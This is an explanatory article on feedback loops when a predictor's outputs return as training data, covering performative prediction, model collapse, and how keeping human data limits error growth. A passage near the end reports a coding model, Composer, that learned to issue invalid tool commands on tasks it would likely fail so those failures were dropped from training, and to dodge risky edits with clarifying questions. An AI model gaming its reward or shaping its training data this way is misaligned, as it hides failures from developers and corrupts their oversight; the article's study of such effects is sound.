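# Feedback loops when a predictor's own outputs enter its future training data

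## How a predictor's outputs come back as training data

A predictor of human behaviour is a system that learns from records of what people did and assigns probabilities to what they will write, choose or do next. Language models are predictors in this sense because their basic training is to guess the next piece of a text that somebody wrote. Recommenders that estimate which video a visitor will click on are also predictors, as are the features in mail programs and code editors that offer to finish a sentence or a line.

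Once a company releases a predictor, its outputs reach the people whose behaviour it predicts. They paste its sentences into web pages, accept its suggestions and watch what it ranks first. Records of all this go into the data set for the next version, creating a feedback loop between the model and its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace concern about such loops to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would alter the activity it described. The best-known concern today is model collapse, in which models get worse over repeated rounds of training on text that earlier models produced, but the loop can have other effects.

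### Log loss and its floor

Most predictors of this kind learn by minimising log loss. If the predictor gave probability *p* to what happened in a recorded case, the penalty for that case is −log₂ *p* bits. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half, three bits for one eighth, and zero for certainty in the right outcome. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over the data set. For a language model, each case is a position in a text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as the average penalty for predicting each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it.

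That average has a floor above zero, because people do different things in circumstances that look identical to the predictor. The floor is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty left in an outcome once the inputs are known. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the relation as an exact identity:

expected log loss = H(Y | X) + the model's own error

Here Y is what the person does, X is the information the predictor has beforehand, and H(Y | X) is the conditional entropy. The model's own error is the average number of extra bits needed because its probabilities differ from the true frequencies. Larger models and more data can reduce this error, but they don't change the entropy.

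Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) note that sometimes even a model with perfect knowledge would not know what the user is about to do. This uncertainty sets a floor on prediction error, which has to be estimated for text in general. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a working value of about 0.59 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes. Among the public models it compares, Kimi-K2-Base has the lowest loss, at about 0.64 bits per byte.

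Cagnetta and colleagues note that the conditional entropy, which is the lowest average loss a predictor can reach, depends only on the data set and falls as the predictor sees more context. When the model doesn't influence the data, this minimum is fixed for a given context length, so any drop in loss means that the model got better. If the model's outputs alter the data, the minimum can change. Measured loss may then fall even if the model has learned nothing more about people.

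### What release does to the data

Textbook supervised learning (fitting a model to examples with known answers) rules out this feedback by assuming that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which predictions can't change. Under that assumption, a developer can hold back some of the data, test the model on it, and expect about the same loss after release.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of a single fixed data distribution, which started a field. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the framework reduces to the textbook case. Otherwise, the developer fits a new model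 to data that resulted from releasing the old one, and people then use the new model under the distribution that its own release produces.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, separates data shifts with an outside cause, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, from shifts that the model itself causes. Only the second kind is feedback. In the review's examples, a prediction can help cause the outcome it forecasts or help prevent it. A bank's model rates an applicant as a likely defaulter, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps cause the default. A hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be back within weeks, so the staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays home. A model trained on the resulting records will link both outcomes to the kind of person involved, even though the responses to the predictions helped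 produce them.

Developers usually respond to either sort of shift by retraining on newer data, as Perdomo and colleagues observe. What retraining does under log loss is simple to state. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes P for the model's probabilities and Q for the frequencies in the next training set, and shows that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model

Pₜ₊₁ = Qₜ

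so each new model reproduces the distribution of the last data set. The rule contains no term for where a piece of text came from. Machine-written and human-written sentences count alike, as do habits that people had anyway and habits that they picked up from the previous model. Everything therefore turns on how Q comes about.

### The text route and the behaviour route

One way is direct copying, as when text generated by a model ends up in later training sets. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) formalize this in *Data Feedback Loops*. Each round, the data set keeps its existing examples and gains *m* new ones labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on all of them. They illustrate it with photographs of female healthcare workers in which nothing visible separates doctors from nurses, and a data set that labels 67% of them as nurses. A model that always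 gives the most common label will label every new photograph as a nurse. If it labels as many photographs as the data set already held, the share labelled as nurses rises to 83%. A model that draws its labels at random in the proportions it learned leaves the share at 67%. The human labels come from the same distribution in every round, so all of the drift comes from the model's labels.

One direct measurement offers weak evidence that machine-written text is more uniform than human text. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) had 18 language models write essays and estimated the essays' entropy at 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word, against 0.72 for a corpus of written American English. Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples are too small for the method, and some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for an entropy. The models also wrote to a single template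 ("Write an essay about ..."), while the corpus spans many genres, and that difference alone could produce a gap.

The behaviour route needs no copying. Here the model changes people, and their own behaviour then enters the record as human data. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently. Average watch time then depends on two things:

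E[Y | X] = α f\*(X) + β h(X)

where f\* stands for something like the quality of the video, h for the platform's own prediction, and α and β for the weight of each. Every recorded minute is a real person watching a real video. A filter that removed machine-made content from the training data would find nothing to remove, and the platform's own influence would stay in the numbers.

The people in the training data may also be unrepresentative of everyone who might use the predictor. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prediction's effects on a sample, such as an app's existing users, from its effects on the population of everyone who might use the app. In their worst case, predictions push the sample's behaviour towards what was predicted and the population's behaviour away from it, so the developer's data make the predictor look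 more accurate than it is for the population.

### Generations and online learning

Loops also differ in speed. Many developers work in generations, where they train a model, release it, collect data, and train the next one. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, most providers of language models train on static data sets or paid labels and release a new model every few months. In online learning, the developer instead updates the model continually on data from its current use.

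Cursor trains Tab, its code-suggestion model, on whether users accept the model's suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in September 2025 the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. In Cursor's simplified scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing none, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. This is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earned reward. Unlike log loss, it scores the model on the effect of its outputs. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

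By March 2026 the company had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released improved versions as often as every five hours, after testing each one. They kept the cycle short because the method works best when the data come from the model being trained, so each update should be based on how people responded to the latest version.

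### Three sign-offs

An invented example shows both routes. Suppose people end their messages with "Thanks", "Best" or "Cheers" in the proportions 60/30/10. A developer trains a predictor on these sign-offs. The predictor has no other information, so its lowest possible average log loss is the entropy of those proportions, 1.30 bits per message. The developer then builds an assistant that always suggests the most common sign-off. In a random half of all messages, people accept the suggestion; in the other half, they write what they would have written anyway.

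Suppose a data set is 60% "Thanks", with two other responses at 30% and 10%. If half of the next data set consists of accepted "Thanks" suggestions from the predictor and the other half keeps the old proportions, the shares become 80%, 15% and 5%. Later shares depend on how people behave.

| Data set | If habits stay fixed | Lowest log loss | If habits follow the last data set | Lowest log loss |
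|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60/30/10 | 1.30 bits | 60/30/10 | 1.30 bits |
| Second | 80/15/5 | 0.88 bits | 80/15/5 | 0.88 bits |
| Third | 80/15/5 | 0.88 bits | 90/7.5/2.5 | 0.55 bits |

If people's habits are fixed, the loop settles after one step, because a model that fits 80/15/5 makes the same suggestion and produces 80/15/5 again. If their habits instead shift to match the last data set, the combined share of "Best" and "Cheers" halves every round. After ten rounds, "Cheers" would close about one message in ten thousand. Each new model is out of date on release, because releasing it shifts the proportions again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this pattern as a runaway loop, in which learners keep updating because the model they released no longer fits the data they observe.

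The first step, from 60% to 80%, comes from the text route alone. A developer who had marked the accepted suggestions could delete them and recover the original 60/30/10 split. The step from 80% to 90% also involves the behaviour route, so deleting the accepted suggestions from the third data set doesn't recover the original split. It leaves 80/15/5, which is what people now write unprompted.

The floor fell from 1.30 to 0.88 and then to 0.55 bits, although the model became no better at predicting what people write on their own, and by one measure became worse. If people's habits stay fixed, a model that fits the second data set gives "Thanks" a probability of 80%. Its average loss on the messages that people finish for themselves is 1.45 bits, compared with 1.30 for the first model.

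### Accident or gain

The fall in loss was a side effect of fitting the predictor to the last data set and using a fixed rule to show the most common sign-off on the screen. If users had disliked the suggestion and avoided "Thanks" because of it, loss might have risen, but the developer would still have trained and released the same first assistant. By contrast, the behaviour of a learner that changes the data *because* doing so lowers its loss would depend on whether the change had that effect.

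*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes, by accident or otherwise. In its terminology, an incentive to cause this shift exists whenever doing so would improve the system's score, and the incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. The paper's example is a system scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The second option does not exist when examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It is available in online learning, because a prediction can affect the cases that arrive later, but whether a learner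 uses it depends on how it is trained.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss after release into two parts accordingly. The first is the new model's loss on the data as they stood before its release, which they associate with learning. The second is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, which they call steering. For a model that predicts 80/15/5, with the data at 60/30/10 before release, the sum is

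0.884 = 1.446 − 0.562

The first term is worse than the 1.295 bits that a fit to people's own habits would have given, so the whole improvement comes from steering. The arithmetic is the same whether the steering was accidental or was learned because it improved the score.

Composer, a commercial coding system that is retrained frequently, learned to shape its own training data because doing so improved its reward, though it was not learning from log loss. Its developers at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until the team changed the reward.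 Jackson and colleagues are describing their own product, and neither behavior required anyone to change their habits.

The loop raises three questions. The first concerns rare cases, which are likely to disappear first when a model's text returns to its own training set: how quickly do they go, and how much human data would keep them? The second is how far people's writing, beliefs and preferences move towards what the model offers, which the sign-off example assumed. The third is whether training rewards the model for changing people, which the size of these effects doesn't settle. A model may change people by accident even if it gains nothing from doing so, but a reward would give it a reason to do more.

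## Why repeated training on a model's own text loses rare cases

On the text route, one model's output becomes training data for the next. In the purest form of the loop, each generation has three steps: draw a sample from the current model, fit a new model to the sample, and throw the older data away. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, set this out as a recursion:

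Sₖ₊₁ = *n* independent draws from the model with parameters Θₖ

Θₖ₊₁ = the estimate fitted to Sₖ₊₁

Each new model is trained only on a sample of the previous model's output. If a rare case doesn't occur in that sample, the new model's training data contains no evidence that it exists.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) named the resulting decay model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion*. LeBrun and colleagues had already trained models on machine-written text in 2021, according to *A Tale of Tails* (2024). The journal version of *The Curse of Recursion*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), divides collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variation.

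### A word that misses one sample

The simplest language model is a table of word frequencies that draws each word independently. Fitting it by maximum likelihood means choosing the probabilities that make the sample most likely, which is the same as minimising log loss. This sets each word's new probability to its share of the sample.

A word of probability *p* fails to appear in a single draw with probability 1 − *p*. It fails to appear in all *n* draws with probability

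(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a word has probability *p* = 0.001, a sample of *n* = 1,000 words will contain it once on average, but there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it won't appear at all. If it doesn't, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later sample can contain it. A word ten times as common has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

The frequencies of surviving words also drift. If the rare word happens to occur three times, the next model learns a frequency of 0.003, and nothing in later training corrects it towards 0.001. Upward and downward errors balance on average, so the word's expected frequency never changes. But a word can recover from any frequency except zero, and over enough generations all words but one reach zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that a word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

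Suresh and colleagues worked out how long this takes. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of still being there after *k* generations is roughly

1 − e^(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ)

The quantity gₖ lies between 1/*k* and 3/*k*. For words that make up a small part of the data, the formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
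|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word that occurs ten times as often lasts about ten times as long. The proof covers only words drawn independently, but the team also tested models that predict each word from the few before it. They started from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and produced a million tokens in each generation. The bounds stayed close to the observed loss of vocabulary. They conclude that forgetting relatively frequent words could take very many generations.

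Phrases are lost more easily than single words. A three-word idiom is much rarer than any of its words, so it can be missing from a sample that contains all three many times. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds that the longer pattern often disappears before the words in it do. The paper also qualifies the claim that a lost item never comes back. Some models fall back on a shorter context when they have no record of the longer one, and they can reassemble a lost phrase by chance. Neural networks also seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so for them a lost case is one that has become too improbable to turn up in practice.

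### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose a predictor describes the hour at which people go to bed with a Gaussian, or bell curve, that has variance σ². To fit the next model by maximum likelihood, take the mean of the *n* sampled bedtimes and then the average squared distance of the bedtimes from that mean. The result is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean sits at the centre of these particular points and not at the true centre. The shortfall equals the variance of the sample mean, σ²/*n*:

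E[new variance] = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

The factor applies again in each generation. With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%.

Shrinking variance removes far more of the tails than of the middle. Suppose bedtimes start with a standard deviation of one hour, and their variance falls to 37% of its original value while the average stays the same. The share of people who go to bed at least an hour later than average falls from 16% to 5%. The share who go to bed at least three hours later than average falls from one in 740 to about one in three million.

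Statisticians usually correct the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. The expected value stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few runs while it shrinks in most. In the example with *n* = 100, a typical run ends at about 36% of the original variance with the correction and about 13% without it. Larger samples slow the collapse, and Suresh and colleagues' bound on the number of generations it takes grows linearly with *n*.

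Meanwhile the mean drifts, because each new estimate differs from the previous one by a random amount. Under maximum likelihood, these steps shrink along with the variance, and the variances of the steps add up to σ². The curve therefore narrows to a spike whose position varies exactly as much as one person's bedtime drawn from the original data. As with the last surviving word, something like a single random member has replaced the whole population.

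### Limited models and imperfect training

Shumailov and colleagues identify finite samples as the main source of error, and the two derivations require no other source. This error would vanish with unlimited data. It compounds because each generation learns the previous generation's sampling errors as if they were features of the world.

A limited model class is another source of error. If the data have two peaks and the model can fit only one bell curve, it will put much of its probability in the gap between them, however much data it is trained on. By itself, this error happens only once, because the next sample comes from a single bell curve, which the model can fit. Neural networks are more flexible, but they can still give some probability to sequences that no person would write. When a model generates such a sequence, the sequence becomes a training example like any other.

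The training procedure can also introduce errors, because the choice of objective and the biases of the optimisation method can distort the result even when data is unlimited and the model can represent the true distribution. The 2023 preprint had counted this error and the error from a limited model class as one source. Sampling errors are as likely to go up as down, but a fault in the training procedure may shift the result in the same direction every time and so build up faster.

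In one demonstration in the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly refitted a mixture of two Gaussians to 1,000 points drawn from the previous fit. The fit was good at first, badly wrong by generation 50, and close to a single point by generation 2,000. By the formula above, a single Gaussian refitted to samples of that size should lose only about 5% of its variance in 50 generations. Rates calculated for the simplest models can therefore be inaccurate for more complex ones.

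The settings used to generate text can cause the loss of rare cases on their own. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point to low temperature, which makes a model favour its likelier options, and to rules that allow only the few most probable candidates. Both remove rare events from the next model's training text. A temperature of one half squares every probability, then rescales the results to add up to one. The 60/30/10 sign-offs from the earlier example become about 78/20/2 after one generation and 94/6/0.07 after two. These figures assume unlimited samples and perfect fitting, so the generation setting accounts for the entire loss.

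Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, found a similar effect in image generation. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step, and developers stop them slightly early because the calculation becomes unstable near the end. This leaves a trace of noise in every output. They proved that these traces compound over generations of training even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Fine detail fades before coarse structure, and clusters that lie close together merge sooner than distant ones. With no fresh data, the distribution drifts towards pure noise and doesn't necessarily narrow.

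### The language-model experiment

For their test on language, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They thought training from scratch would use too much energy, so they fine-tuned the already trained model on a new text, Wikitext-2. They gave the fine-tuned model each 64-token block of the original text as a prompt, had it write the next 64 tokens, and collected these continuations into an artificial data set as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that set and used it to generate another, continuing for nine generations. They repeated the experiment five times and tested every generation on human-written text.

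The team measured perplexity, which is two raised to the power of the log loss in bits. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the human text lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. The team then trained each later generation with either none of the original data or a random 10% of it. By the ninth generation, perplexity had risen to 53 without original data and 37 with it, according to *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI.

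The original human data probably account for much of that difference, but the models that kept those data also trained for ten passes over their training set rather than five.

The generated text also deteriorated. Given a passage about English church towers, the model trained on human text continued with more about churches. The ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The team tested whether repetition was causing the collapse by penalising models for repeating themselves. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models were at least as prone to collapse.

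Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the text that later models wrote. A larger share of that text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but there was also a new tail of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. A long tail in the output therefore doesn't show that rare human cases have survived, because it may consist of accumulated errors.

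The experiment made collapse more likely by generating text with beam search, which follows the five most promising continuations at each step and discards the rest. This favours probable text and so removes rare cases even before sampling error does, whereas the derivations assume random draws. Taking the prompts from human text in every generation made collapse less likely, as did the original model's earlier training, which had taught it words missing from the synthetic data. In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned models. Average perplexity also doesn't show which words or habits the models have lost.

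### What later work found

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) counted rare words directly. Its small character-level language model was retrained from scratch in each generation on 60,000 characters of text, starting with Darwin's writing. After six generations on purely synthetic text, the model covered 4% as many rare words as at the start, compared with 41% when fresh human text made up 30% of the data. Its error on human text rose by 1.77 bits per character.

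The loss was much faster than sampling alone would predict. Under the formula above, even a word that occurred only once would have about a 24% chance of lasting six generations. According to the paper, most of the damage came from the first generation, when the model misspelled most of the rare words it tried to write. Suresh and colleagues' slow rates are therefore limited reassurance, because they apply to learners that copy their data almost perfectly, and a small neural network doesn't.

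Severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be weaker in realistic training, according to a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues cited in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026). The most important assumption is that developers discard the old data at each generation. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many studies found the error stays bounded if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it.

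*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) offers developers a way to estimate which rare groups are at risk with a particular mix of human and synthetic data, without running the whole loop. The user first defines a rare group and its core, the group's most typical members. A run fails if, after six generations, the model produces core members at less than half their original rate.

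Their method divides the problem into two parts. Probability theory gives the chance that the next training set will contain a certain number of group members, as it did for the rare word. How a model responds to a training set with that many members has to come from experiment, but experiments lasting a single generation are enough. Multiplying the parts together gives the risk of failure:

R = μ P₀ P₁ P₂ P₃ P₄ P₅ h

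Here μ gives the probability of each starting count, each P gives the probabilities of moving from one count to another in one generation, and h gives the probability of failure for each final count.

The team tested ten types of generative model on two-dimensional data, with only 128 examples in each generation. For nine types, the average difference between the forecast and observed risk was 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the standard version of DDIM, a diffusion method that generates its output without added randomness, the average difference was 16.4 points. Its outliers built up over successive generations, so its behavior in a single generation did not reliably predict its later behavior.

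The method also needs new measurements whenever the source of distortion changes. In a test on images, measurements made without added noise put the estimated risk of failure at 9%, but 35% of the noisy runs failed. Nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model, and it can't warn about a rare group that the developer hasn't defined.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain habit, and a model's probability for it falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The log loss each time the habit occurs doubles from about 10 bits to about 20, but the habit is so rare that the average log loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. A score that counts only how often the model's top guess is right wouldn't change, since the habit was never the top guess.

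Testing on data from the loop can hide the problem, because the test set has lost the same rare cases. As in the sign-off example, measured loss can fall while the model gets worse at predicting the original population.

Counting how many members of a rare group the model produces can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested this with images of T-shirts and bags, where bags made up 20% of the originals. They added noise to the synthetic images before each round of training. After six generations, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had changed some T-shirts enough for the classifier to count them as bags, and had made typical bags less typical. This happened even though 72 of the 128 training images in each generation were new real images.

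Averaging over repeated experiments can also hide the loss. After ten generations, a word that originally occurred once in 1,000 has vanished from about 84% of runs, but in the remaining 16% it is about six times as common as before, so its average frequency across runs is unchanged. A developer releases a model from only one run, which has most likely lost the word.

To catch early collapse, a developer has to test rare cases separately and on data from people. Xie and Hu also suggest watching for falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences, and rising probabilities on tokens that were already common.

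### Unusual people

When a model predicts people, the rare case may be a dialect phrase, an uncommon career or an unusual bedtime. Shumailov and colleagues argue that preserving low-probability events matters for fairness because such events often concern marginalised groups. They infer this from the mechanism, as their experiments didn't measure predictions for any group of people.

A minority may remain in the data while the differences within it disappear, so that the model treats its members as more alike than they are. In a dataset of 100,000 records, one per person, a religious community with 100 members would be almost certain to survive ten generations of random sampling. A custom that only one member follows would have a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

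Rare habits are also spread across many people. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated habits, each of which one person in a thousand has. By the same arithmetic as for the missing word, 37% of people have none of them, so 63% have at least one. If repeated training removed all of these habits from a model's predictions, the model would still be right 99.9% of the time about whether a person has any particular one, but wrong about at least one habit for those 63%.

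## When human data prevents the loss

Under replacement, developers throw the old data away at every generation. If they keep it, the error usually stops growing.

Under accumulation, developers keep the original human data and add each new batch of synthetic data to it, and each new model trains on the whole pool. Training therefore takes more compute each time. For this reason, *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) also studies a fixed budget, where the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of constant size from it.

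### Why the error stops growing

Suppose each generation estimates people's average bedtime from a batch of records, and write e₁, e₂ and so on for the random sampling error in each batch. Under replacement, every model starts from its predecessor's estimate and adds a new error:

estimate after n generations = true average + e₁ + e₂ + ... + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their variances add up. After *n* generations the expected squared error is *n* times that of the first model.

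Under accumulation, the pool for generation *n* contains *n* − 1 older batches, whose average is exactly the previous estimate. It also contains one new batch, whose average is the previous estimate plus eₙ. The new batch makes up only 1/*n* of the pool, so it moves the estimate by eₙ/*n*:

estimate after n generations = true average + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + ... + eₙ/n

Dividing an error by *i* divides its variance by *i*². The expected squared error is therefore the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*², a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

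Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that the same sum governs linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. With *T* examples per generation and noise of variance σ² in the recorded answers, the expected squared error is

replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

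The formula for replacement comes from earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's when new data replaces the old, and 1.63 times when data accumulates.

Part of the benefit comes from training on more data. To separate this effect from that of keeping the old data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a developer who discards the old data each time but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The sum then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*, which grows slowly but without limit and reaches about 5.2 after 100 generations. A developer could keep the sum bounded by enlarging the synthetic sets faster, though *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that the sets must grow faster still if the estimates are biased.

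Accumulation also stops the bell curve from narrowing to a spike. Kazdan and colleagues proved that with *n* records per generation, the expected variance settles at a fraction of the original equal to

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) ≈ 1 − π²/(6n)

With 100 records per generation, it settles at 98.4% of the original.

The word that occurs once in 1,000 also does better. Its original occurrence stays in the pool, so it can't vanish, whereas under replacement it usually vanishes within ten generations. The chance that all ten synthetic batches miss it is about 5%. That would leave it at one eleventh of its original frequency, but a later model could still reproduce it. This calculation assumes, as before, that each model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly.

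### Experiments with text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, the largest with 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories called TinyStories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. Loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new collection replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new collection to the old one, for every model size and sampling temperature they tried. Models trained on larger, purely synthetic collections still got worse, but more slowly, as the mathematics predicts.

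TinyStories is an odd substitute for human data because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it, at a kindergarten reading level. The experiment still tests whether later models drift from their starting point, but that starting point has a small vocabulary and probably few rare cases to lose.

The team ran similar tests on models that generate the shapes of drug molecules, where accumulation kept the loss roughly constant over eight generations. Their third test used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, and a kind of image generator called a variational autoencoder. Here accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include less common features such as glasses and accessories, even though every original photograph was still in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite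 an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a model with a different architecture, trained on a much smaller data set, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation, but they don't explain why the results differ.

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned larger language models, versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Loss on the original kind of data again rose when model outputs replaced the earlier training data, but not when they were added to it.

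They then tried the fixed budget in five settings, including language-model training. The loss was between those of the other two regimes, and it usually levelled off, at a higher value than under accumulation. With batches of equal size, only 1% of the pool is original data after 100 generations, so a small and shrinking share of human data can be enough to keep the loss from growing without limit. Adding a little synthetic data lowered the loss when human data was scarce, probably by filling gaps between the examples, but any amount raised it when human data was plentiful.

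### A floor that more data can't lower

Developers collect more data because they expect better models, so a loss that merely stays level may still be a bad result for them. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens to this expected improvement when a fixed share *p* of the training data is synthetic and the synthetic data differ systematically from the real data. They again used linear regression. With plenty of data, sampling error disappears and the fitted model becomes a blend:

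fitted weights = (1 − p) × true weights + p × synthetic weights

The blend misses the true weights by *p* times the difference between the two sets. Squaring this gives the error that remains however much data the developer adds:

error floor ≈ p² × mismatch

where the mismatch is the average squared difference between the true and synthetic answers. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and warn that a synthetic share of as little as 1% can cause it.

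The warning is correct, but when 1% of the data is synthetic, the floor is only one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. If the mismatch is as large as the random noise in the data, sampling error falls to the level of the floor only when the developer has about 10,000 examples for each input. When half the data is synthetic, this happens at about four examples per input. A small synthetic share therefore matters most when the data set is enormous or the mismatch is large. The mismatch could be large for rare cases, since a model that has lost a case entirely will be badly wrong about it.

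Using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent the loss. In the theory, poor synthetic data generally do more damage to larger models until parameters outnumber training examples. Beyond that point, increasing the model's size can reduce the damage but not remove it. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2 language models and image networks support the theory.

### The dispute over definitions

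The results of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Strong Model Collapse* are compatible, though the papers are often cited against each other. In the bedtime example, the squared error after 100 generations of accumulation is 1.63 times the first model's. If all 100 batches had come from people, it would have fallen to about one hundredth of the first model's. Accumulation has kept the error bounded, but the 99 additional batches have not reduced it.

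Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that keeps growing. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, instead define it by comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

| Source | What counts as collapse | Does the bedtime example collapse under accumulation? |
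|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error grows without limit | No |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Performance declines until the model is useless | No |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | More data stop improving the model | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Error is much larger than with the same amount of natural data | Yes |
| Shumailov and colleagues, early collapse | The model loses information about rare cases | The average error doesn't settle it |

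*Model non-collapse* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a precise definition of collapse. Both it and Wu and colleagues refer readers to Schaeffer and colleagues' *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) for a fuller discussion of the competing definitions. Much of the argument over whether collapse is "avoidable" goes away once each side states its definition. The remaining disagreement is about which assumptions fit real training, especially whether synthetic data contain random errors that average out or a systematic mismatch that doesn't.

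### When accumulation fails

The π²/6 bound depends on each new batch moving the pooled estimate only slightly. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied accumulation for maximum likelihood estimation in general. Zhang and Chen (2026) write in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* that this work shows avoiding collapse requires regularity conditions. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that Barzilai and Shamir's main guarantee also requires batches that grow over the generations.

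Zhang and Chen describe a case in which the estimate can change abruptly. Researchers with thousands of possible predictors, such as measurements of gene activity, often rank them and keep only the highest-ranked ones for the final model. If synthetic labels change the ranking, this step may discard a relevant predictor, and the final model then cannot use it. Accumulation helps only if the relevant predictors still rank high enough in the pooled data. If the ranking has reversed, a larger pool only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

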